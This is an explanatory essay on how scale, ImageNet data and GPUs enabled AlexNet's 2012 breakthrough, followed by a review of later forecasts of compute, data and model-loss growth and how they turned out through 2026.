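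Most computer vision researchers still dismissed neural networks. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet at the University of Toronto and described it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. In a prologue to the paper's 2017 reprint, they recalled that the leading vision conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun around the time AlexNet won the ImageNet competition. The conference's stated reason was that a neural network gives no insight into how to design a vision system.

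Slow computers, a shortage of labelled images, or poor training methods may have held neural networks back before 2012. Moravec blamed slow computers for AI's stagnation in general. The biggest difference between the earlier digit-reading network and AlexNet was scale.

| | Digit reader, 1989 | AlexNet, 2012 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | about 9,800 | 60 million | about 6,000 times |
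| Training images | 7,291 | 1.2 million | 165 times |
| Numbers per image | 256 | 150,528 | about 590 times |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 6 × 10¹⁰ | 5 × 10¹⁷ | about 8 million times |
| Training time | 3 days | 5 to 6 days | about 2 times |

The 1989 compute figure assumes six FLOP for each multiply-add, as OpenAI's estimate for AlexNet does. AlexNet's training did eight million times as much arithmetic in about twice the time, so it ran roughly four million times as fast. At the 1989 speed, it would have taken over 60,000 years. Moore's law would account for a factor of about 2,900 of the speedup over those 23 years. The rest came from GPUs, and probably from software that was faster than in 1989.

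### AlexNet

Krizhevsky trained the network in his bedroom at his parents' house on two Nvidia GTX 580s, consumer graphics cards that cost about $500 each. The contest had 1,000 categories, and its main measure of error was the share of test photographs whose correct category was not among a program's five best guesses.

AlexNet had 650,000 units in eight layers. The first five layers were convolutional, and in the last three, every unit connected to every unit of the layer before. Each convolutional layer held at most 1 percent of the parameters, but removing any one of the middle layers raised the share of wrong first guesses by about 2 percentage points. The team concluded that depth was essential.

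"ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks," the 2012 paper that introduced AlexNet, lists the unusual parts of the network's design in order of importance, starting with the function that each unit applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. The standard function flattened out for large sums, where adjusting a parameter hardly changes the output, so the network learned slowly. AlexNet's units replaced negative sums with zero and left positive sums unchanged. In a test on small photographs, a network with these units reached the same training error six times faster than one with the older units. The team wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks using the older units.

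AlexNet used two GPUs because the network was too large for one card's 3 gigabytes of memory. Each card held half of the units, and the cards exchanged results only at certain layers. This lowered the error by 1.2 points compared with a smaller network on one card. Two changes to the way layers pass on their results lowered it by another 1.2 and 0.3 points.

Even 1.2 million photographs were too few to keep a network with 60 million parameters from memorising them. The team trained on random crops and mirror images, which multiplied the number of training examples by 2,048, though many were nearly identical. They also used dropout, a recent technique from Hinton's group. Each training step randomly switched off about half of the units in certain layers, so no unit could rely on particular others. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps.

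A single network of this kind had an error of 18.2 percent. Averaging the predictions of five networks lowered it to 16.4 percent. The winning entry added two networks first trained on all 15 million ImageNet pictures and reached 15.3 percent. The runner-up, which combined several classifiers based on hand-designed descriptions of image patches, had an error of 26.2 percent. A single network without extra data therefore accounted for 8 of the 10.9 points between the two entries. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus later rebuilt the network from its published design and came within 0.1 points of the reported error.

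Krizhevsky and his co-authors expected their results to improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". Larger networks and further inventions also helped. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists the winning error rate in the ImageNet competition as 6.7 percent in 2014 and 2.25 percent in 2017, compared with about 5 percent for a trained person.

### How ImageNet was built

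The researchers who built ImageNet did not have neural networks in mind. Fei-Fei Li had worked on programs that learn a new category from a handful of pictures, but a program flexible enough to handle the variety of real objects tends to memorise a small collection. In *Where have we been?*, a talk on the project's history, Li and Deng (2017) described their answer to this problem as a shift of focus from modelling to data. Other collections recorded more detail, such as the outline of every object, but had far fewer pictures. PASCAL, one of the best known, had about 30,000.

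Li's team took its categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, so that a husky is a kind of working dog and a working dog is a kind of dog. WordNet has about 80,000 groups of nouns with the same meaning, and the team wanted 500 to 1,000 pictures for most of them, or about 50 million in all. They searched for the category names on several image search engines, sometimes adding a broader word, as in "whippet dog", and also searched in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009, *ImageNet*). This gave them over 10,000 candidate pictures per category, but only about one in ten search results was right.

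People therefore had to check the candidates. Li and Deng estimated the work for 40,000 categories with 10,000 candidate pictures each. With three people checking each picture, at two pictures a second, it came to 600 million seconds, or about 19 years without a break for one person. They considered letting software do part of the job, but decided that a collection labelled by machines could be no better than the best programs of the time. Banko and Brill's voted labels had run into a similar limit.

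The solution was Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Between 2007 and 2010, 49,000 workers from 167 countries took part. Workers made mistakes, and some categories were harder than others, so at least ten people judged a sample of pictures from each category. Deng and colleagues used these answers to calculate how far they could trust later votes. Two votes in favour and none against meant a 97 percent chance that a picture showed a cat, but only an 83 percent chance for a Burmese cat, so the harder category needed more votes. When a separate group checked 80 categories, 99.7 percent of the pictures were labelled correctly.

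Deng and colleagues showed that ImageNet was useful by recognising objects without a neural network, finding the most similar pictures in the collection. The annual contest began in 2010 and attracted entrants from more than fifty institutions, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). In their 2017 talk, Li and Deng listed the revival of neural networks among the project's unexpected outcomes.

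### Neural networks on graphics chips

Until 2007, anyone who wanted to use a GPU for something other than graphics had to rewrite the calculation as a series of drawing operations. A convolutional network from 2006 ran only about four times as fast on a GPU as on a CPU, a computer's general-purpose processor. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, which let people program its GPUs in a language similar to C, and the speedups became much larger.

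In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) worked on networks that learn from unlabelled images. Recent networks of this kind had between 1.6 and 3.8 million parameters at the time, and the three researchers wanted to train networks with 100 million. Processing a million examples with a 45-million-parameter network took more than a day on a dual-core CPU but 29 minutes on a GPU. The GPU was between 12 times faster, for small networks, and 72 times faster, for large ones.

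These speeds depended on keeping the parameters in the GPU's memory. When a program copied two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers to the GPU, multiplied them and copied the result back, the multiplication took only 0.5 percent of the time. Raina and colleagues cited Banko and Brill's gains from more text to explain why speed mattered. They thought larger networks or more training data might bring similar benefits.

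Scherer and Behnke (2009) wrote in *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors* that ordinary CPUs were inadequate for training convolutional networks on large sets of high-resolution images. Their GPU version was about a hundred times faster.

Many researchers thought deep networks had a more basic problem. During backpropagation, the signal that tells each layer how to change tends to shrink at every step back from the output, so the early layers hardly learn. Researchers usually dealt with this by first training the layers one at a time on unlabelled data. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) asked whether such networks just needed more training time. They trained plain networks with up to nine hidden layers, using ordinary backpropagation on one GPU. On every pass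 through the MNIST digits, they slightly distorted each image, so the network almost never trained on the same image twice.

Cireşan and colleagues' best network, with 12 million parameters, misread 35 of the 10,000 MNIST test digits, four fewer than the previous record. It trained for 114.5 hours on a GPU, which ran the training calculations about 40 times as fast as a CPU, so the run would have taken about six months on a CPU alone. They estimated that CPUs had been at least 20 times slower when researchers first tried such networks on MNIST in the 1990s, so the same run would have taken at least ten years then. They concluded that progress in hardware might matter more than progress in algorithms. The improvement was small, but the result is good evidence that researchers had mistaken a shortage of computing power for a flaw in the method. The same group's convolutional networks won four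 image competitions between May 2011 and September 2012.

### Karpathy's re-run of the 1989 network

In 2022 Andrej Karpathy repeated LeCun's 1989 experiment, then modified it to see which changes helped. The original images had probably been lost, so he shrank MNIST digits to the same size and used as many for training and for testing as LeCun had. His copy made 82 errors on 2,007 test digits, compared with 102 in the original. Training had taken three days on a Sun workstation in 1989 and took about 90 seconds on his laptop, roughly 3,000 times faster.

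Karpathy then added newer methods one at a time, keeping the earlier changes. He also trained on 50,000 digits, about seven times as many.

| Version | Training digits | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's copy of the 1989 network | 7,291 | 4.09% |
| Loss function used for classifiers today | 7,291 | 4.38% |
| Newer rule for adjusting parameters | 7,291 | 3.59% |
| Images shifted by up to one pixel | 7,291 | 2.19% |
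| Dropout and AlexNet's type of unit | 7,291 | 1.59% |
| 1989 methods with more data | 50,000 | 2.74% |
| Newer methods with more data | 50,000 | 1.25% |

Newer methods alone cut the errors by about 60 percent, and more data alone cut them by about a third. Together they cut the errors by about 70 percent, slightly less than if the two effects had multiplied. Karpathy also made more passes through the original data with the 1989 methods, but the results barely improved.

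But most of these gains would have needed more computing time in 1989. The newer methods required 80 passes through the data instead of 23, which would have turned three days of training into almost 12. The run on 50,000 digits made 100 passes and processed about 30 times as many examples as the original run, so it would have taken the Sun workstation about three months.

Karpathy's experiment is the closest thing to a controlled test of what was missing, because he could change one ingredient and hold the others fixed. It probably overstates the contribution of better methods somewhat, since he checked every change against the same test digits. Reading digits is also far easier than recognising photographs. Karpathy ran out of easy improvements on such a small network, and many later inventions, such as shortcuts between layers, help only in much larger ones. The Transformer's advantage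 over the LSTM also grows with scale. Karpathy concluded that a time traveller to 1989 would eventually have needed a bigger computer.

### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020) argued in *The Hardware Lottery* that chips often determine which research ideas succeed. An idea wins the hardware lottery if it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks, which in her view lost this lottery for decades.

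CPUs can carry out any complicated series of instructions, but data must travel between the processor and its memory through a single channel. Training a neural network consists mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which quickly fills that channel. Researchers were calling for highly parallel machines by the early 1980s, and engineers built some chips for neural networks around 1990. These projects did not last, because each new chip design was expensive and no consumer market existed to pay for it. Most of the parallel machines that were built suited the logic-based programs of mainstream AI. Moore's law also discouraged special designs, since the next general-purpose processor would soon match their speed.

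Video games provided the market for GPUs that neural networks had lacked. Le and colleagues had trained a Google network on 16,000 CPU cores. Hooker pointed out that a project a year later solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

The arithmetic for drawing a scene happens to resemble the arithmetic for training a neural network, so neural networks benefited from chips developed for games. Without games, cheap parallel chips would probably still have arrived, but later, because the end of Dennard scaling was already pushing chip makers towards parallel designs and Nvidia meant CUDA for general computing.

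It is hard to say whether neural networks won because of GPUs or because they were better. Rival methods could run on the same GPUs, but some would have gained less. One was sparse coding, which describes each image as a combination of a few building blocks. The winner of the first ImageNet contest had used a version of it. Raina and colleagues' GPU program sped up sparse coding 5- to 15-fold, compared with 70-fold for large neural networks. Hooker's argument that neural networks won because they suited the available hardware fits the timing well, but this evidence cannot show that a different method on different chips would have done better. Hooker wrote that it is hard to model how an idea would have fared on other hardware.

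The same question now applies to neural networks with non-standard designs. Hooker described how capsule networks, an alternative way of recognising objects, ran reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on chips optimised for large multiplications. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises a similar concern, that chips designed for Transformers may hold back other kinds of text generator.

### If only one ingredient had arrived

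Cireşan's digit network roughly shows what computing power could do without much data, since it combined a GPU with an old training method and a small dataset. It set a record on a task that other programs already did almost perfectly. Recognising objects in photographs would have been much harder. In 2011 Hinton asked Jitendra Malik, a vision researcher who doubted neural networks, what would convince him. Malik suggested the PASCAL contest, and when Hinton said its dataset was too small, he suggested ImageNet. AlexNet tended to memorise its training data even with 1.2 million photographs, which suggests that Hinton was right about PASCAL. GPUs without ImageNet would probably have brought more records on small tasks but no sudden change of opinion about neural networks. This is less certain for a company like Google, which later trained on 300 million photographs labelled by software.

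With ImageNet but no GPUs, the breakthrough that AlexNet made in 2012 would probably have come some years later, and from a large company. In the first two years of the ImageNet contest, entrants had the dataset, but the leading ones used older methods. The best published error on the 2010 test photographs fell only from 28.2 to 25.7 percent before AlexNet reached 17.0. AlexNet could have been trained without GPUs, but much more slowly. If a GPU was 40 to 60 times as fast as a CPU, as Cireşan's group found for its own networks, each run would have taken two CPUs between 7 and 11 months. Krizhevsky spent much of 2012 adjusting settings, which takes many runs. A company with thousands of processors could have managed that.

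The evidence is strongest on what better methods alone could have achieved. Karpathy's results suggest that a researcher in 1989 who knew the methods of 2022 could have built a much better digit reader. The researcher still could not have trained a network to recognise photographs as well as AlexNet, because even with the 44-fold saving in training computation that Hernandez and Brown measured, the 1989 workstation would have needed well over a thousand years.

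For most of the period before 2012, computing power limited neural networks more than labelled data did. In 1989, LeCun's group would have needed three months of training to make good use of seven times as many digits. Labelled data became the tighter limit only after GPUs were easy to program. In the years just before 2012, Raina and colleagues could already train 100 million parameters in about a day, but most labelled photograph collections had only tens of thousands of images. In the 2017 reprint, Krizhevsky and his co-authors called ImageNet "the essential missing ingredient", which is a fair description of those years but not of 1989.

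## Predictions that the growth would continue or stop, and what happened

In 2012 Krizhevsky and his co-authors expected faster GPUs and bigger datasets to keep improving their results, and they were right. By 2020 training compute was growing so fast that it was hard to see how the growth could last. Some researchers calculated when money, chips or text would run out. Others projected the growth years or decades ahead to estimate when AI would match human work.

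Moravec was largely right about hardware prices but expected the wrong kind of program to run on the machines. Later forecasts also need checking for whether they came true and whether they did so for the reason the forecaster gave.

### The price of halving the error

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) argued in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* that each further improvement would take far more computing power than the last. They reasoned that an estimate's error usually falls with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times the data. Large networks also tend to have at least as many parameters as examples, so the network has to be four times bigger too. Training compute then rises 16-fold, the fourth power of the improvement.

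In practice, the compute required had risen even faster. Thompson and colleagues collected results from more than a thousand papers and reported in a 2021 summary for *IEEE Spectrum* that compute had grown with at least the ninth power of the improvement, so halving the error took about 500 times as much compute. They estimated that a network with 5 percent error on ImageNet would cost $100 billion to train, and concluded that the field would have to find much more efficient methods or accept slower progress.

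The formulas that OpenAI used to plan larger models predict even smaller gains from added compute. By Kaplan's formula, halving a language model's loss takes about a million times the compute. Both sides agreed that returns diminish steeply, but they disagreed about how much a small improvement is worth. Thompson and colleagues judged progress by the error on a fixed test, and on ImageNet they were roughly right. The best networks' first guess was wrong for about 11.5 percent of photographs in 2020 and about 9 percent in 2022. But users of language models did not need the loss to halve. GPT-4's loss on OpenAI's own test is only about 8 percent lower than GPT-3.5's, yet on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, GPT-4 scored 126 at its release and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 113 a few months later.

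Researchers also found more efficient methods, as Thompson and colleagues had hoped, and the compute needed to reach a given loss fell by a factor of nearly three each year. Companies increased their spending at the same time, and progress did not become unaffordable in the years that followed.

### Outrunning any budget

In January 2022 Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, asked in *AI and Compute* how long training compute could keep doubling every 3.4 months. They estimated that a model on that trend line at the end of 2021 would cost about $450 million to train. If the compute that a dollar buys doubled every four years, the training cost would double about every 3.7 months. After 16 doublings, or about five years, a single training run would cost 65,000 times as much, which is more than the US economy produces in a year.

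Lohn and Musser expected a slowdown long before that. Besides the cost, they pointed to the limited supply of AI chips and to the congestion that occurs when thousands of processors exchange results. They thought progress would increasingly depend on better algorithms and on fitting models to particular uses.

The prediction that training compute would stop doubling every 3.4 months was correct, but fairly safe, since no company can spend a country's entire output. By Epoch AI's estimate, Grok 4 cost roughly half a billion dollars to train in 2025, so spending reached the level the trend had projected for 2021 about three and a half years late. Growth slowed but did not stop. The compute of the largest language models kept rising about fivefold a year, and AI did not improve any more slowly as a result. A trend that cannot continue at its present rate may stop, or it may settle at a lower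 rate that companies can afford for years.

### The supply of human text

Hoffmann's correction called for far more tokens per parameter, which made a shortage of text more likely to limit growth. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) compared the growth of training datasets with the amount of text people have written. They forecast that developers would use up high-quality text, such as books, news and scientific papers, by 2026, and lower-quality text between 2030 and 2050.

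In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues revised their forecast of when training would use up the stock of public human text. Experiments had shown that well-filtered web pages can train a model as well as carefully chosen collections, and that a model can benefit from training on the same text several times. They now estimated the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens that year. If datasets grew about 2.4-fold a year, as they estimated, a training run would need the whole stock by about the beginning of 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032.

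The 2022 forecast failed because it assumed a fixed boundary between good and bad text, and better filtering shifted that boundary. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much such filtering helps. They trained small models on different combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The text in the 2025 collection came from scrapes of the whole web, sometimes filtered by a program trained to recognize text that improves a model. Newer data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and newer designs and training methods cut it 3.7-fold.

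These models used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's training compute. Patel and Han warned that careful selection of training text may matter less for large models. A small model has room for only the most useful text, while a large one can also learn from a lot of mediocre text. They also thought better designs were mainly valuable for keeping very large training runs stable, which a comparison of small models cannot show.

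It is too early to tell whether the 2024 estimate is right. Patel and Han report that developers train some models on up to 100 times as much text as Hoffmann's rule recommends, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. If that means 2,000 tokens per parameter, a model with 150 billion parameters would already train on 300 trillion tokens. Laboratories also train on text that other models wrote. Patel and Han did not test whether such text can replace human writing, and thought that progress in predicting text would stall if it cannot.

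### Small models that beat large ones

Sara Hooker, who had described the hardware lottery in 2020, argued in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that training compute has become a poor guide to how good a model will be, even where money and text are available. Smaller models regularly outperform much larger ones from a year or two earlier, because better data, distillation and further training after text prediction can all substitute for size. She thought developers who rely on scaling laws would miss where the next gains come from.

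One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that Llama 3 8B overtook the following year with less than a twentieth of the parameters. Llama 3 8B also scores higher on Epoch AI's index, at 116 to Falcon's 112. It took about a fifth of the compute to train, so better methods and data more than made up for the difference.

On the same index, larger models still score higher when they are trained the same way. The three Llama 3.1 models have 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and score 115, 125 and 129. The second gain is much smaller, which looks like the diminishing returns that Hooker described. But the second increase in size was also smaller, about sixfold instead of ninefold, and it came with no additional text, because Meta trained all three models on the same collection.

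Hooker's argument describes 2023 to 2025 well, especially at OpenAI, but it fits 2026 less well. Within months of her essay, the loss of OpenAI's models began to fall much faster.

### Cotra's forecast from the human brain

The best-known long-range forecast built on compute comes from Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. In *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020), a draft report, Cotra estimated when AI would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Moravec had priced running a brain-sized program, while Cotra priced training one. The calculation has three parts:

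1. **Compute needed.** Cotra put the brain at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. A person who has lived 30 years has lived for about a billion seconds, which gives 10²⁴ FLOP for everything a human learns. At the other extreme, all the nervous systems in the evolutionary history of humans may have performed about 10⁴¹. Most of Cotra's probability lay in between, on estimates of what it would take to train a brain-sized neural network by ordinary methods.
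2. **Better methods.** Cotra assumed that the compute needed would halve every two to three years.
3. **Compute available.** A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, and Cotra assumed that this would double every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1 percent of the largest economy's output.

For each year, the forecast gives the probability that the compute available by then exceeds the compute needed. This probability passed one half around 2050. In 2022 Cotra moved that date to about 2040, partly because AI that automates AI research might be enough to bring about the rest, and partly because training on short tasks seemed more likely to suffice.

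It is too early to check the date Cotra predicted, but the assumptions for 2025 forecast compute very well. They imply a largest training run of about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶. xAI spent about half as much as Cotra assumed but got more than twice as much compute per dollar, so the errors in the two assumptions roughly cancelled.

Cotra assumed much too little progress from better methods. If the compute needed halves every two to three years, it falls three- to sixfold in five years. At the rate Ho and colleagues measured, a halving every 8.4 months, it falls about 140-fold. Using that rate and leaving the rest of Cotra's model unchanged would have moved the forecast for transformative AI many years earlier. The 2022 revision also moved the forecast earlier, but mainly for other reasons.

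### Four limits up to 2030

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI looked less far ahead in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024). They estimated the largest training run that each of four physical limits would allow, rather than extending the trend. The table gives their middle estimates, each of which could be off by a factor of about ten.

| Limit | Largest training run in 2030 (FLOP) |
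|---|---|
| Electric power for the data centres | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| Production of AI chips | 9 × 10²⁹ |
| Training data, including images and video | 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Delays as signals pass through the network and between chips | 3 × 10³¹ |

Power is the tightest limit. Llama 3.1 405B trained on a cluster that drew about 27 megawatts, and a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs about 5,000 times as much compute. Sevilla and colleagues expected chips to become four times as efficient, shorter number formats to double that efficiency, and training to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, but the run would still draw about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or some 6 gigawatts, about the output of six large nuclear reactors. They judged that companies could probably find that much power by 2030, especially by spreading a run over several sites. The run would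 also require hundreds of billions of dollars, which companies might not be willing to spend.

The trend held for the first year. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train in early 2023, and fourfold growth a year from there gives 5 × 10²⁶ by the middle of 2025, which is what Grok 4 took. But in November 2026, when the same growth would have produced a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, Grok 4 was still the largest publicly known. Companies may have trained larger models without publishing enough detail for outsiders to tell. The forecast for 2030 could still come true, because getting from Grok 4 to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP takes threefold growth a year.

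### OpenAI's loss record

Outsiders had guessed for years about whether larger models were still getting better at predicting text. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's own measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, even though they showed competitors where OpenAI stood. He wanted laboratories to agree not to cross common limits, based partly on the loss, until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German report on the post, lists the main figures. The loss was measured on a fixed set of OpenAI's internal source code that the models had not trained on. The third column of the table is calculated from the second.

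| Model | Loss | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Models of late 2026 | below 0.8 | below 2.2 | large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | breakthroughs on open mathematical problems |

Pachocki recalled that soon after OpenAI switched to the newest model, solutions to long-open problems appeared one after another in a single chat thread. He expected that a loss between 0.68 and 0.70 would bring further abilities that would change the field, but he did not know which ones. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a commentary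 on the figures.

METR, where Cotra, who made the 2020 forecast, now works, analysed the same data two days later. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two joined straight lines to the losses of 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If the faster rate continues, the loss will fall from 0.76 into Pachocki's window in about five months, compared with about three years at the older rate.

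Estimates of the change range from four to ten times, depending on how the lines are fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. All the measurements come from one dataset of one company's code, and OpenAI acknowledged that the dataset is small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift the loss by itself. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI trends, suspected that the bend might be an artefact of the measurement. The blog's author doubted this but thought it possible.

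### Why the loss started falling faster

METR could not determine the cause because OpenAI's chart shows dates but not the compute used for each model. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the chart as evidence that text prediction was still improving, but wanted a version with training compute on the horizontal axis.

Kaplan's formula from 2020 predicts, roughly, that the loss should fall about 7 percent a year if compute grows 4.1-fold a year, and about 12 percent if better methods add another factor of three. OpenAI's loss fell only about 2.4 percent a year until early 2026 and has since been falling at a rate of almost 20 percent a year. Over the whole four years it fell from 0.99 to 0.76, an average of a little over 6 percent a year. The formula describes web text, not code, so the comparison shows only orders of magnitude. Still, it suggests that the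 slow years need explaining as much as the fast one.

One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, argues that the company failed for two years to scale up the text-prediction stage, then solved the problem around March 2026. On this account, it then applied two years of accumulated research at once and had plenty of unused compute for training larger models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described that month's model as two years of research coming to fruition. gw called this the leading explanation and criticised METR for leaving it out.

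Anthropic's figures, which Kaplan published in December 2026, fit this account fairly well. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss was already falling before then, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies use different test data, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. If gw is right, the seven-fold figure mostly reflects one company's delay, and the steeper line shouldn't be extended very far. But that company could catch up only because larger training runs worked.

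### Gains that the loss does not show

AI improved quickly while the loss of OpenAI's models stayed nearly flat. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses but scored 126 and 153 on Epoch AI's index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives a cleaner example. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. The commentary on Don't Worry About the Vase concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after the text-prediction stage, except for GPT-4.5, which was a larger model.

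People who predicted in 2022 that AI would keep improving were therefore right, but those who expected the improvement to come from ever larger models learning to predict text were wrong about these three years at OpenAI. The best models on Epoch AI's index have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that, within a few months, developers used more reinforcement learning, models began to write out long chains of reasoning before answering, and companies spent more compute on each answer. Progress sped up at that time on three of the four measures Epoch AI examined, but not on the fourth, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

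The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist broke the index down by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024. Anthropic's did so only in late 2025, a speedup that many people credited to AI coding assistants. Each company's rate of improvement rose once, by about the same factor, which suggests that Anthropic's rose later because it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later, rather than because of coding assistants.

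The 2026 break in the loss raises the opposite puzzle, because neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's shows a matching acceleration. METR researchers suggested in December 2026 that models also differ in how well they use a long output, a skill that can raise test scores while the loss hardly changes. OpenAI's models may have gained more from that skill in some years and from better text prediction in others. This is a hypothesis from a research note, which METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

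Reinforcement learning and generating long answers also use a great deal of compute. The compute argument therefore still holds if it is broadened to cover all the compute a company uses for experiments, training and running its models. This broader version is harder to test because companies rarely publish the total.

### If growth in compute slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used this broader total to work out what a slowdown would do. They started from METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half of the time. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months, and OpenAI's spending on compute for research and training also grew at a steady rate. Their model has two assumptions:

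- The time horizon depends on effective compute, meaning training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods.
- Better methods come from experiments, and the rate at which researchers find them depends on the compute available for those experiments. New ideas may get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

When experiment compute grows steadily, the second assumption makes methods improve at a rate proportional to that growth. Both parts of effective compute then depend on the same budget, which gives

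growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute.

γ measures how strongly the horizon responds to effective compute, λ how much additional experiments help, and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. If all three stay constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. A company that spends less therefore slows its progress through both smaller training runs and slower research.

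Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the methods stay nearly the same. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose with compute along roughly parallel straight lines over about four orders of magnitude, and a single slope explained 91 percent of the variation within the families. The lines flattened at the highest levels of compute, perhaps because Meta trained all its Llama sizes on the same text. After a correction based on Hoffmann's formula, the slope explained 95 percent. Whitfill and colleagues considered this consistent with their model but not decisive, because they had tested only two families.

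They then applied the model to OpenAI's own projections, in which spending on compute grows at about the old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI that completes one-month tasks half of the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80 percent success rate, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because models reach them later, after more years of slow growth.

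The time horizon no longer doubles every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a discussion of METR's revised estimates, puts the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months, and METR reported 3.6 months in November 2026. Compute did not start growing twice as fast, so something the forecasting model leaves out must have made the horizon grow more for a given increase in compute, probably the shift to reinforcement learning and long reasoning. METR reported a horizon of 27 hours for the best public models, which is between two and three doublings short of a month of work (about 167 hours). At the recent pace, models would reach a month in the second half of 2027, before either date that Whitfill and colleagues gave.

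Their main claim, that slower growth in compute would slow AI, is untested because no slowdown on that scale has happened. It also depends on compute being the only bottleneck in research. If AI systems supply more of the labour, methods could keep improving while budgets level off, and the delays would be shorter. Whitfill and colleagues assumed this would not happen. Pachocki thinks AI research could see a burst of discoveries like the one in mathematics as early as 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins.
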